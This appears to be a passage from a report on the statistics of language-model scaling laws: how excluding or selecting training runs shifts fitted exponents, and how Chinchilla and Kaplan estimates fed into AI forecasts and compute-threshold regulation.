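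Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher was a good test of whether models had become much too large, but it couldn't settle whether the best ratio was 20 or 60 tokens per parameter. Under the refitted law, Gopher's loss should be about 0.026 higher than Chinchilla's, while a 40-billion-parameter model with the same budget would be only about 0.003 above the best possible loss.

The strongest reply to the critics is that the Chinchilla paper did publish an interval, and it was too narrow by a factor of roughly 20 to 50. The error stood for about two years in one of the field's most influential papers. During that time, other researchers used the fitted constants in theories of why scaling laws exist, in calculations of how to divide compute between training and use, and in forecasts. It is hard to know how many of them paid attention to the interval. Those who did would have been more confident than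 if the paper had given only the estimate of 0.46, so in this case publishing no interval would have been less misleading.

This is a good argument against trusting an interval merely because it was published, but a weaker argument for leaving intervals out. The fault also distorted the point estimate, which would have been just as wrong without an interval. Because the interval was implausibly narrow, outsiders had a clear reason to suspect a problem. Besiroglu and colleagues could compare its width of 0.001 with what 400 runs can normally support, which they could not have done with the exponent alone. To find out what was wrong, they also needed data from the runs themselves, which they could recover only because the graph happened to be a vector file.

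## How the choice of runs changes the fitted law

Even with a full table of runs, researchers have to decide which ones to fit. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five of the 245 runs they recovered from the Chinchilla graph. Other researchers drop their smallest models, discard the start of each training run, or keep only the best result at each compute budget. A bootstrap interval is calculated only from the runs that remain, so it doesn't show how much the fitted law would change if they chose different runs.

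### How one dropped run changes a fit

Suppose the largest run in the five-run example from the first section had gone badly and finished at a loss of 2.35 instead of 2.25. The researcher could keep the run or drop it.

| | All five runs | Without the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.132 | 0.148 |
| 95% parameter interval | 0.103–0.162 | 0.131–0.165 |
| Typical scatter in excess loss | 7% | 2% |
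| Forecast loss at 10^24 FLOP | 2.08 | 2.03 |
| 95% prediction interval | 1.99–2.20 | 1.99–2.09 |

Fewer runs usually mean wider intervals. Here the prediction interval shrinks by about half, because the dropped run caused most of the scatter.

Whether the researcher was right to drop the largest run depends on why its loss was high. If the learning rate was wrong, the four remaining runs give the better forecast. But the high loss could also be the first sign that progress is levelling off. Raising the assumed floor from 1.80 to 2.05 brings the curve closer to all five runs and gives a forecast of 2.17, which is outside the narrower interval. Without the largest run, the researcher would have little reason to consider a higher floor.

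### Small models and early training

Very small models often do worse than the trend for larger ones. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found this for image and video models with about 10,000 parameters. The context length was 3,072 tokens for the larger images and 4,096 for video, and the researchers speculated that such small models can't use that much context well. Li and colleagues list the paper among those that drop their smallest models, but the paper only describes these models as off the trend and gives no rule for excluding them.

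Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule for choosing runs. They left out single-layer models because the loss changes abruptly between one layer and two.

Excluding tiny models, such as those with one layer, is usually sensible because large models aren't built that way. If tiny models do unusually badly, including them makes the curve too steep and the forecast for large models too optimistic. But excluding them leaves runs that cover a shorter range, which makes the exponent less certain.

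Early checkpoints raise a similar problem. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) studied models that learn by trial and error, mostly in video games, and got a good fit only after excluding the start of training. For most of their experiments, dropping about the first 1/64 was enough, which in one set of games meant 3 million of 200 million steps.

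They also tested how much the cutoff matters, using a simple task in which models label handwritten digits. They fitted the same law to an early, a middle and a late period of training. The exponent for training experience was much lower in the early and middle periods, especially in the versions of the task where rewards depended least on earlier actions. They used the late period for their main results because the models reached the best performance possible for their compute only in that period. An interval calculated from one period would not have included this variation.

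For the same task, Hilton and colleagues plotted only the middle 16 of 20 seeds. This makes the average steadier, but it also shortens the error bars. If the results follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the middle 16 is about two-thirds that of all 20.

### Outliers and failed runs

The five Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded had losses up to 70 percent higher than other runs with similar compute. All five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, the lowest ratios in the data. The Chinchilla equation fitted these runs poorly, and the researchers didn't know why the losses were so high.

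"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" reports fits with and without five of the 245 runs. Including them raised the exponent for data, β, from 0.366 to 0.452, and its standard error from 0.02 to 0.054. The constant B rose from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650. These are large changes for so few runs, especially as the fitting method already limits the influence of outliers.

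The effect of the five runs on the practical advice is less clear. With the five runs included, the appendix gives the exponent a, for the best model size, as 0.512, almost the same as without them, but the α and β in the same table imply 0.567. At Gopher's budget, the printed constants give a best ratio of about 6 tokens per parameter, compared with 18 for the main fit. Besiroglu and colleagues report 25.6 for the fit with the five runs but don't name a budget, and the printed constants give that ratio only near 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Their main conclusion, that the original Chinchilla constants fit poorly, holds with or without those runs.

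Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a similar exclusion in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which studies training models repeatedly on the same text. According to Li and colleagues, Muennighoff's team removed runs that did badly because the model had too many parameters or had seen the data too many times.

Researchers who reused that study's results made different choices again. Bryant and Liu started from 324 results and averaged those with the same model size, amount of data and training length, which left 232. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports a fit to only 158 runs, one for each configuration.

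Keeping one run per configuration is simple, but it discards evidence about noise. Bryant and Liu found 18 configurations with more than one result. The typical spread was 0.027, but in three configurations the results differed by 0.17 to 0.36, as much as the typical error of the best equations on held-out runs. Some of these results may come from variants of a run rather than exact repeats, so the spread may not all be seed noise.

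Researchers can also exclude outliers after fitting. Li and colleagues report that Maor Ivgi and colleagues, in a 2022 paper, removed outlying solutions from their bootstrap. If those solutions came from an optimizer that got stuck, removing them corrects an error. But if they came from unusual resamples of the data, removing them makes the confidence interval too narrow.

A few of Henighan and colleagues' image models diverged late in training (their loss rose instead of falling), and the worst case visibly disturbed the trend with model size. A researcher can reasonably drop failed runs like these if the law is meant to predict the loss of a successful run, but the forecast then leaves out the chance of failure, which matters to anyone paying for the run.

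### Keeping only the best runs

Many studies train each model with several learning rates and keep the one with the lowest loss. Li and colleagues did this for their own models because badly tuned runs can distort a fitted law.

Keeping the best of several runs is good practice, but the best of several noisy results is partly lucky. If five learning rates were equally good, the lowest of the five losses would on average be 1.2 standard deviations below the typical loss. It would also vary about a third less than the loss from a single run, so the points would look less noisy than they are. The luck mostly cancels out if every model gets the same number of tries. If small models get more tries because they need less compute, they will look too good compared with large ones, and the fitted curve will be too flat.

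Some researchers go further and fit only the lower edge of the runs' losses. Henighan and colleagues plotted loss against compute for models of many sizes and forced their curve to lie below the lowest losses. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits only the best loss at each compute budget. Both do this because the law is supposed to describe the best use of a given amount of compute, and most of the runs have the wrong model size for that.

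The lower edge depends heavily on the luckiest runs, because one unusually good run can move it but an unusually bad run has no effect. The bootstrap also works poorly here. A resample can leave out the best run at a given budget but can never contain a better one, so the resampled edges all lie on or above the original.

A plot of the selected points can also make the fit look better than it is. In Hilton and colleagues' graph of the best model size, every point lies exactly on its line. They warn that this was bound to happen, because they calculated the points from the fitted law.

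### Which exclusions bias the law

Excluding runs is easiest to defend if the researcher chooses the rule before seeing the fit, states it and applies it to every run. It also helps if the rule depends only on settings such as model size or tokens per parameter. If the equation is correct, such a rule makes the constants less precise but doesn't bias them. A rule based on the loss can bias them even then, because it tends to remove runs whose loss was high by chance and keep those whose loss was low by chance.

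Real exclusions often fall in between. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed the five runs they excluded because the losses were high, but they could have written the exclusion rule in terms of tokens per parameter. The resulting law would not apply to models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which hardly matters in practice.

Henighan and colleagues tested models on many types of mathematics problem but left two types of probability question out of their main curves. Larger models had a worse loss on these questions, though they answered more of them correctly, and the researchers explained that including the poor loss would dominate the trend. Their smooth curve is therefore a fair description of the other problem types, but not good evidence that loss improves smoothly on every type.

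Hilton and colleagues chose their cutoff partly by looking at the fit. Their published procedure is to plot the curve, check whether early data skews it, and exclude more if it does. They also released their data and code, so anyone can try another cutoff. But a good fit after this procedure is weak evidence for the equation, because they kept excluding early data until the fit was good.

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports power-law fits to models trained on 25,000 to 3.2 million words. The researchers set five criteria for an adequate fit before looking at the results, and none of the main fits passed. Although one explained 96.5 percent of the variation in loss, a straight line against the logarithm of data size did better on a standard measure that penalizes extra constants. When the researchers held out each of the eight data sizes in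 turn, the power law predicted at most two of them to within two standard deviations.

Czech and colleagues applied the same eight-step filter to six sets of runs, and for Llama 3 they reported how many points each step removed. Filtering the Chinchilla runs reduced the share of compute that the parabola method was estimated to waste from 37.9 to 12.5 percent. This improvement isn't surprising, because they designed some of the steps to remove biases they already knew about.

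### Refitting the same runs in different ways

Li and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla equation to different selections of runs to test how much the choice matters. They used the recovered Chinchilla runs, the runs released by Porian and colleagues, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters, though not every test used all three sets.

| Change to the runs | Result |
|---|---|
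| Only models with up to about 100 million parameters | Large shift in the best ratio of tokens to parameters |
| Only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter | Best ratio below 18 at budgets above 10^22 FLOP |
| Only runs with at least 22 tokens per parameter | Best ratio above 22 at budgets above 10^22 FLOP |
| One learning rate for every model | Very different laws depending on the rate |
| Runs at all learning rates, good and bad | Nearly the same law as with tuned rates |
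| Checkpoints from the middle of training added | Sometimes a more stable fit, but not reliably |

They also tried a limit of 400 million parameters, but the shift they single out came from the lower limit.

The results for tokens per parameter are the most worrying for a planner. A laboratory that expected a low ratio and trained only low-ratio models would have found its expectation confirmed, and so would one that expected a high ratio and trained only high-ratio models. Both selections would give about the same answer if the equation were right and the data plentiful, so either the equation is wrong or there were too few runs to determine the ratio. The experiment can't show which. Li and colleagues mostly present single curves without intervals, so some of the shifts could be due to the extra uncertainty that comes with fewer runs.

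A close fit can mislead because an error that changes smoothly with model size can alter the fitted exponents while leaving very little scatter. Li and colleagues tried a learning rate of 0.001, which was best for their largest models, and 0.004, which was best for their smallest. Using 0.001 for every model gave the lowest fitting loss of all the options, even though it left the small models badly tuned.

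Using 0.004 gave the law closest to the one in the Chinchilla paper, but the published constants were wrong, so the match isn't a reason to prefer 0.004. The same applies to using checkpoints, which also tended to bring the fit closer to the published law.

### Many checkpoints from one run

Researchers add checkpoints because they require almost no extra compute, and Li and colleagues note that this is often the only affordable way to get enough data. But checkpoints from one run are not independent, so ten of them provide less information than ten separate runs would.

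Suppose each of R runs supplies m checkpoints, and the errors of any two checkpoints from the same run have correlation ρ. For estimating something that differs only between runs, such as the effect of model size, the checkpoints are worth roughly

Rm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent points. With 20 runs, ten checkpoints each and a correlation of 0.8, the 200 points are worth about 24. A formula that treats them as 200 independent points gives an interval almost three times too narrow. Resampling whole runs instead of individual checkpoints largely avoids this.

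Checkpoints have another problem that resampling can't fix. Most training runs lower the learning rate toward the end, which reduces the loss, so a checkpoint from halfway through a long run usually has a higher loss than the end of a run planned to stop there. Hilton and colleagues knew that accurate exponents can require a separate run for each training length, but they used checkpoints because separate runs were too expensive and hard to tune. They looked for a schedule that worked at many lengths and warned that their exponents were still uncertain.

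### The spread of tokens per parameter

Choosing which models to train can have the same effect as dropping runs later. Many studies train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, often about 20. Kricheli and colleagues show why this makes it hard to separate the effects of model size and data.

If D = kN for every run, the Chinchilla equation becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

When α and β are equal, the last two terms merge into (A + B/k^α)/N^α, so fitting the runs can determine the sum A + B/k^α but not A and B separately. The exponents usually differ a little, so in principle A and B can be estimated separately. But Kricheli and colleagues prove that a standard measure of how hard it is to distinguish A from B grows with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents.

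In an invented example, two laws both have E = 1.8 and both exponents equal to 0.35, but one has A = 480 and B = 1,500 and the other has A = 200 and B = 2,299. At 20 tokens per parameter, they predict the same loss for every model size (2.51 for a model with a billion parameters), so no number of runs at that ratio could show which is right. At 200 tokens per parameter, they predict 2.31 and 2.20 for the same model. The first law gives a best ratio of 26 tokens per parameter, and the second gives about 1,070.

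Kricheli and colleagues trained two sets of small models to test how the choice of runs changes the fitted law. One set used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 data sizes in a grid, which gave a wider spread of ratios. They then used each set to predict the same held-out runs.

| | Fixed ratios | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained in the fitted runs | 98.5% | 95.3% |
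| Variation explained in held-out runs | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Average prediction error on held-out runs | 0.237 | 0.156 |

The fixed-ratio runs lay closer to their fitted curves but gave worse predictions. On the Wikipedia data, one pair of fits gave very different values for the exponent a, 0.36 with fixed ratios and 0.68 with the grid. The grid's better coverage didn't make its value trustworthy, because that fit put the floor at zero, which is implausible for text.

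The mathematical argument is convincing for studies that use a single ratio. The benefit of a wider spread is less certain for studies that already use several. The models had at most 77 million parameters, and most of the ratios were far below those used in practice. In a small test with ratios of 10 to 15, the grid did better in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. When the researchers drew equal-sized subsets from ten public collections of runs, some with models of over a billion parameters, the more varied subsets did better only half the time.

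Kricheli and colleagues also derived a quick test of whether a planned set of token-to-parameter ratios is varied enough. A plan that splits the runs between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter passes. One that splits them between 20 and 100 fails, though it can still pass a more exact calculation. Of 24 published studies they checked, 11 passed. Most of the others missed by less than a factor of four, which the researchers say leaves the split between model size and data poorly determined but doesn't make the fit useless.

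The Chinchilla study's runs covered a wide range, from 0.036 to 341 training tokens per parameter. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded are at the low end of that range. Runs with extreme ratios are the most useful for separating the effects of model size and data, but the equation is also most likely to fit them poorly, so a researcher removing outliers may discard them first.

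## How point estimates entered AI forecasts and policy

If missing error bars made forecasters, executives or lawmakers overconfident, it should be possible to find someone who took a particular number from a particular paper and whose conclusion an honest interval could have changed. This section calls a link between a scaling law and a forecast or decision documented if the people who relied on the scaling law said so in writing, plausible if the timing and content fit but nobody wrote it down, and unsupported if nothing connects the two.

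### Kaplan's advice and the large models of 2020 to 2022

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised training very large models on a relatively modest amount of data and stopping well before the loss levelled off. They based this advice on an exponent of 0.73 for how the best model size grows with compute, which they reported without a confidence interval. Over the next two years, several laboratories trained models with more than a hundred billion parameters on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reversed the advice after estimating an exponent near 0.50.

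OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 cites Kaplan's analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual. For most of the other models, the link to Kaplan is plausible but not documented. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the field had followed Kaplan, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cautions that it is unclear which recipe many developers used.

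Even GPT-3 didn't follow Kaplan's rule closely. Gundlach and colleagues convert the rule into a best model size of 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73, where C is compute in FLOP. The table compares it with three real models and with the corrected Chinchilla law. The last two columns are new calculations for the same compute.

| Model | What the laboratory trained | Kaplan's rule | Corrected Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|---|
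| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 510 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 53 billion parameters, 990 billion tokens |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 800 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion parameters, 270 billion tokens | 1.1 trillion parameters, 130 billion tokens | 89 billion parameters, 1.6 trillion tokens |

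All three models were too large by the corrected law but much smaller than Kaplan's rule implies. The laboratories seem to have favored larger models, as Kaplan advised, without applying the exact exponent, perhaps because of hardware limits or caution. Under the corrected law, a smaller model trained on more data could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40 percent less compute. If OpenAI had followed Kaplan's rule exactly, it would have wasted about 80 percent of the compute.

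An ordinary confidence interval around Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 would probably not have warned readers that the value might be near 0.50. If Kaplan's runs had determined the exponent about as precisely as the Chinchilla runs do, with a standard error of 0.018, the 95 percent interval would have been about 0.69 to 0.77. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an error as large as the interval's margin of 0.035 changes the recommended model size by about 28 percent, while the difference between 0.73 and 0.50 changes it by a factor of five.

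The interval would have missed because the error came mainly from the experimental setup. Gundlach and colleagues summarize two 2024 papers on the causes, by Tomer Porian and colleagues and by Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song. Kaplan's models were small, the parameter count left out embeddings, and every model used the same number of learning-rate warmup steps, however short its training. Every run shared these choices, so every bootstrap resample would have too.

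A range of estimates made with different methods might have helped, whereas a confidence interval alone would have made a laboratory more confident in the wrong number. Kaplan and colleagues could have refitted the law with embeddings counted, which needs no new training and would have changed the exponent noticeably. They could also have repeated some small runs with a shorter warm-up, which would have needed only a little compute.

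### Chinchilla constants in forecasts of transformative AI

The clearest documented use of Chinchilla's constants in forecasting is Epoch AI's Direct Approach. It estimates when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues to estimate how much compute would make a model's writing very hard to tell from an expert's.

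The method relies on the gap between a model's loss and the floor E. If the floor represents human text perfectly, the gap measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. With a smaller gap, the judge has to read more tokens. Epoch's central assumptions are that a human judge should need roughly 21,000 tokens to identify the machine, and that a human needs about 53 times as many as an ideal judge. The ideal judge would then need about 400 tokens. With a gap of 0.01, those 400 tokens would give odds of about 50 to 1 that the text came from a machine.

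The forecast therefore depends on how much compute would bring the loss within about 0.01 of the floor, far closer than any run used to fit the law. The next table lists that amount of compute for several sets of constants.

| Constants in the Chinchilla equation | Compute for a loss within 0.01 of the floor |
|---|---|
| Original, rounded as published | 6 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Both exponents raised by 0.05 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
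| Both exponents lowered by 0.05 | 1 × 10^39 FLOP |
| Corrected refit | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |

Epoch gave each exponent a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is why the table uses that value. Using the published constants without a range would have made any forecast badly overconfident. The Chinchilla paper's interval for the exponent a was only 0.001 wide, so Epoch's forecast was better for ignoring it.

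Epoch's distributions described the fitting error poorly, though. Epoch gave the constant B a standard deviation of 25, about 50 times smaller than the standard error in the later refit, but its distributions for the exponents were more than twice as wide as the refit's standard errors. Epoch also listed a separate distribution for each constant and mentioned no correlation between them, although B and β have to rise together to fit the runs. Drawing B and β independently produces many curves that the data rule out.

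Epoch also miscopied a constant, listing A as 306 where the Chinchilla paper has 406. If the model used 306, the compute in the first row of the table would fall by slightly more than half. That difference is small next to a spread of ten orders of magnitude, but it would matter to anyone using the equation as a precise formula.

The corrected constants lower the compute requirement by a factor of about 200, which would bring the forecast forward. Epoch last updated the page in March 2024, shortly before its researchers published the correction. The correction is still smaller than the spread Epoch had already allowed for.

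Other parts of the model probably matter more than the fitted law. Epoch's method gives a rough upper bound on the compute required, so Epoch shrinks the distribution toward 10^25 FLOP by a factor of 5/7 on a logarithmic scale. This reduces a requirement of 10^32 FLOP to 10^30, about the same change as the Chinchilla correction would make. Epoch also changed its assumptions about investment and algorithmic progress during 2023. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* records a median arrival date of 2036 for the version released in May 2023. The later version has a median of 2029, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 90 percent chance by 2084.

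The same post compares the model with superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. With their estimates for some of its inputs, the model gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, they put the chance at 3.75 percent. No plausible interval around β would explain a disagreement that large. Either the superforecasters hadn't thought through what their estimates implied, or they didn't believe the model.

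Matthew Barnett, the researcher behind the approach, called it "very speculative" in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* and thought it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting. In a comment on *A Compute-Based Framework for Thinking About the Future of AI*, Barnett gave a personal estimate centred on 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, so the range within one standard deviation runs from 10^29 to 10^35 FLOP. In this case, forecasters used point estimates from a paper and added more uncertainty than the paper reported.

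Wide ranges also appear in forecasts that don't use scaling laws. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. In late 2025 it put this length at 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR had found earlier that this length doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the interval covers about two years of progress, which a reader can't tell from the central figure alone.

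### Chinchilla constants in estimates of algorithmic progress

Forecasters also need to know how quickly better methods reduce the compute required for a given result. In a 2024 paper, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions caused this improvement.

They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older kind, then fitted a power law to the lowest losses each kind reached at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the advantage of transformers grows with compute. They estimated a total gain of 3,360 times by extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023 and tens of thousands of times the compute of their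 largest transformer run.

Gundlach and colleagues report 95 percent intervals of at most ±0.001 for the exponents. If the LSTM exponent is off by 0.001 and the curve still passes through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain changes by a factor of about 1.4, for a range of roughly 2,400 to 4,700 times. When they made a much larger change, moving the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction, the gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

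The wider range is more believable because the points come from the lower edge of training curves, so many share a run and their errors are not independent. Differences between studies are also far larger than 0.001. Gundlach and colleagues note that Porian and colleagues found transformer exponents from 0.092 to 0.106, while Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues expect most of their own error to come from tuning, data and the assumed floor rather than from curve fitting.

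The narrow interval suggests that their result is clearly below the 22,000 estimated by Ho and colleagues. The wider range includes 22,000, so the experiments can't show whether any gap is left to explain. The sensitivity test in the appendix was more useful than the narrow interval, which would have led a reader who relied on it to draw too strong a conclusion.

Their broader conclusion is more robust. They attribute most of the gain to the switches from LSTMs to transformers and from the Kaplan scaling rule to the Chinchilla rule, both of which bring larger benefits as compute grows. These two changes still accounted for most of the measured progress when the exponent gap changed by 25 percent.

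Gundlach and colleagues used Chinchilla's original rounded constants to estimate that switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's made training 3.7 times more efficient at the 2023 compute budget. The corrected constants give about 2.4. Their total doesn't change, because they measured the whole gain from LSTMs to well-proportioned transformers and used Chinchilla only to divide it into two steps. The correction would raise the gain from the first step, from LSTMs to transformers trained on Kaplan's advice, from 352 to about 550 times.

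### What laboratory leaders have claimed

In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He added that spending more brings continuous and predictable gains, and that the scaling laws predicting them "are accurate over many orders of magnitude". He gave no error figure or interval in this passage and named no paper. He was plausibly drawing on the published laws, since OpenAI researchers wrote the best known of them.

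Whether the claim about accuracy is true depends on whether "accurate" means fitting existing data or forecasting beyond it. The seven orders of magnitude in Kaplan's paper were the range of the fitted data. Forecasts beyond the data have covered a smaller range. The forecast of GPT-4's loss covered at least four orders of magnitude, with no published error figure, and the forecast for Delphi covered about two and a half.

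The claim about intelligence is harder to defend. Scaling laws predict loss, which follows a power law rather than a logarithm. In the five-run example from the first section, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29 percent of the remaining excess loss, so each reduction is smaller than the last. Intelligence would rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase only if each equal percentage cut in excess loss added the same amount of intelligence. Altman's post includes no measurement of that relationship, and forecasts of particular skills have often been poor, including those of the Delphi models' scores on school mathematics. An interval around a loss exponent would not have fixed this, because the doubtful step is the one from loss to intelligence.

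Some researchers made a more careful claim. Samuel Bowman wrote that scaling laws precisely predict "some coarse-but-useful measures" of how capable future models will be (quoted in Willison, 2023). He called this a powerful tool for driving investment, because it lets teams propose projects costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that they will pay off. *Can bigger-is-better ‘scaling laws’ keep AI improving forever?*, an article for general readers, goes further, saying the laws inform much of the industry's rush to buy chips and build data centres.

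Scaling laws plausibly encouraged this spending, and Bowman's account describes how. But neither piece shows that an investor relied on a particular exponent, or would have spent less after seeing an uncertainty interval. Large improvements in the models themselves could also have persuaded investors.

An uncertainty interval would matter to an investor who used a scaling exponent. With Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. With 0.045 it takes about five million times, and with 0.055 about 300,000 times. A 10 percent error in the exponent would look small on a graph, but it changes the compute required by a factor of three to five.

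### Compute thresholds in law

Several governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. In 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

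Officials have justified these numbers by referring to the models that existed at the time. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says the EU threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and the Commission may change it as the state of the art moves. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes a letter from Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Wiener defended SB 1047's 10^26 threshold as a clear way to exclude models that current evidence showed could not cause critical harm.

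These explanations contain no exponent or fitted curve, so the claim that lawmakers took 10^25 or 10^26 from a fitted scaling law is unsupported. The drafters did rely on the general idea that more compute makes models more capable, and the EU Act's preamble describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities.

The thresholds are round numbers at or just above the training compute of the largest existing models, as one would expect if lawmakers had simply looked at a list of those models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) interprets the laws this way. It places the frontier models of the time between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the EU threshold captured the leading models and the US threshold was meant for the next generation.

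Cost estimates at these thresholds are rough too. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) assumes chips that perform 8 × 10^14 operations per second and cost $2 an hour, which puts a run of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million and a run of 10^25 at about $7 million. The European Commission's figure for 10^25 is tens of millions of euros. A law that uses a compute threshold to exclude small companies therefore relies on an uncertain cost estimate, and this uncertainty does not come from curve fitting.

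Press coverage sometimes misstated the quantity itself, as well as omitting its uncertainty interval. The ABC News article describes the thresholds as operations per second, but the laws set them as total operations over training. At Clark's rate, 10^26 operations per second would take more than a hundred billion chips.

Whether an interval would have changed the thresholds depends on their purpose. To pick out the largest models at a given time, a regulator only needs capability to rise with compute, whether the exponent is 0.05 or 0.06. But if a threshold is meant to mark where models become dangerous, the regulator needs to know how much compute produces a given capability, which is very uncertain. The rival curves that Mlodozeniec and Frei found differed by a factor of at least 14 in the compute needed for a given loss, while the EU and US thresholds differ only by a factor of ten. Predicting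 dangerous capabilities from loss adds further uncertainty.

### Hooker's criticism and the replies

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that none of the policies justified the threshold it set and that how thresholds became so popular is very hard to trace. Hooker doubts that scaling laws could justify the numbers. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 data points, and the laws predict loss much better than they predict the abilities that worry regulators. Policymakers also need precise predictions far ahead, where the laws are weakest.

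The argument about justification is convincing, and Hooker's account is consistent with the official explanations, which give a purpose for the thresholds but no calculation. The criticism of small samples is fair when applied to the scaling-law literature but weaker when applied to the thresholds, since no one has shown that lawmakers used scaling-law fits to set them.

Hooker also argues that the relationship between compute and performance is changing quickly, and points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B. This is good evidence that a fixed threshold will miss some capable models, though comparing the models' sizes exaggerates the difference in compute. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained Llama on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times the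 compute. The models also came from different developers and were trained on different data, while a scaling law describes models trained with the same method.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, because it correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They also accept that the proxy depends on scaling laws continuing to hold. But they want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, before tests of what a model can do. A company can estimate its compute before training starts and can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. Outsiders can check it without seeing the model.

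The EU AI Act partly follows this design. A company whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing one. Regulators can therefore correct mistakes in both directions, so an imprecise threshold does less harm than it would if it directly determined which models a company could release.

Others defend thresholds on practical grounds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the California bill, told ABC News that compute was by general consensus the best available measure. The EU's AI Office, however, has called training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities and is looking for alternatives,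 according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The Commission's scientific service later published an outside study, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which recommends keeping thresholds as a way to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It supports the link between compute and performance by citing Wikipedia's article on neural scaling laws and a graph of 231 language models, but warns that compute doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks. The study came out after the Act, so it can't explain why lawmakers chose 10^25. It does suggest that advisers to regulators use scaling laws mostly as a general finding and make little use of the exponent's size.

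Reporting an interval on a scaling law would not address some of the most serious problems with compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold could match one above it by using more compute to answer each question, though it adds that an older model may be unable to make good use of a hundred thousand times more. A regulator could not predict the size of either effect from the training exponent, even if it were measured perfectly.

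Forecasts of how many models the thresholds will capture do come with intervals. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306, but its policy discussion repeats only the median. Leaving out the range makes little difference here, because even 103 models would be at least five times as many as Erben and colleagues think regulators should single out. At either end of the interval, the EU threshold will capture less advanced models along with the most advanced ones unless the Commission raises it.

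## Reporting standards that have been proposed

Most proposals for better reporting are checklists of questions that authors answer when they submit a paper. Others call for researchers to publish more than they usually do, such as a table of their runs, a forecast made before the large run, or the range of curves that fit the data about equally well.

### A checklist for scaling laws

Li and colleagues followed their survey of 51 papers with a checklist for scaling-law studies. The full version has 24 questions in four groups.

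| Group | Questions | What authors explain |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | 5 | Its form, variables and constants, where it comes from, and what it assumes |
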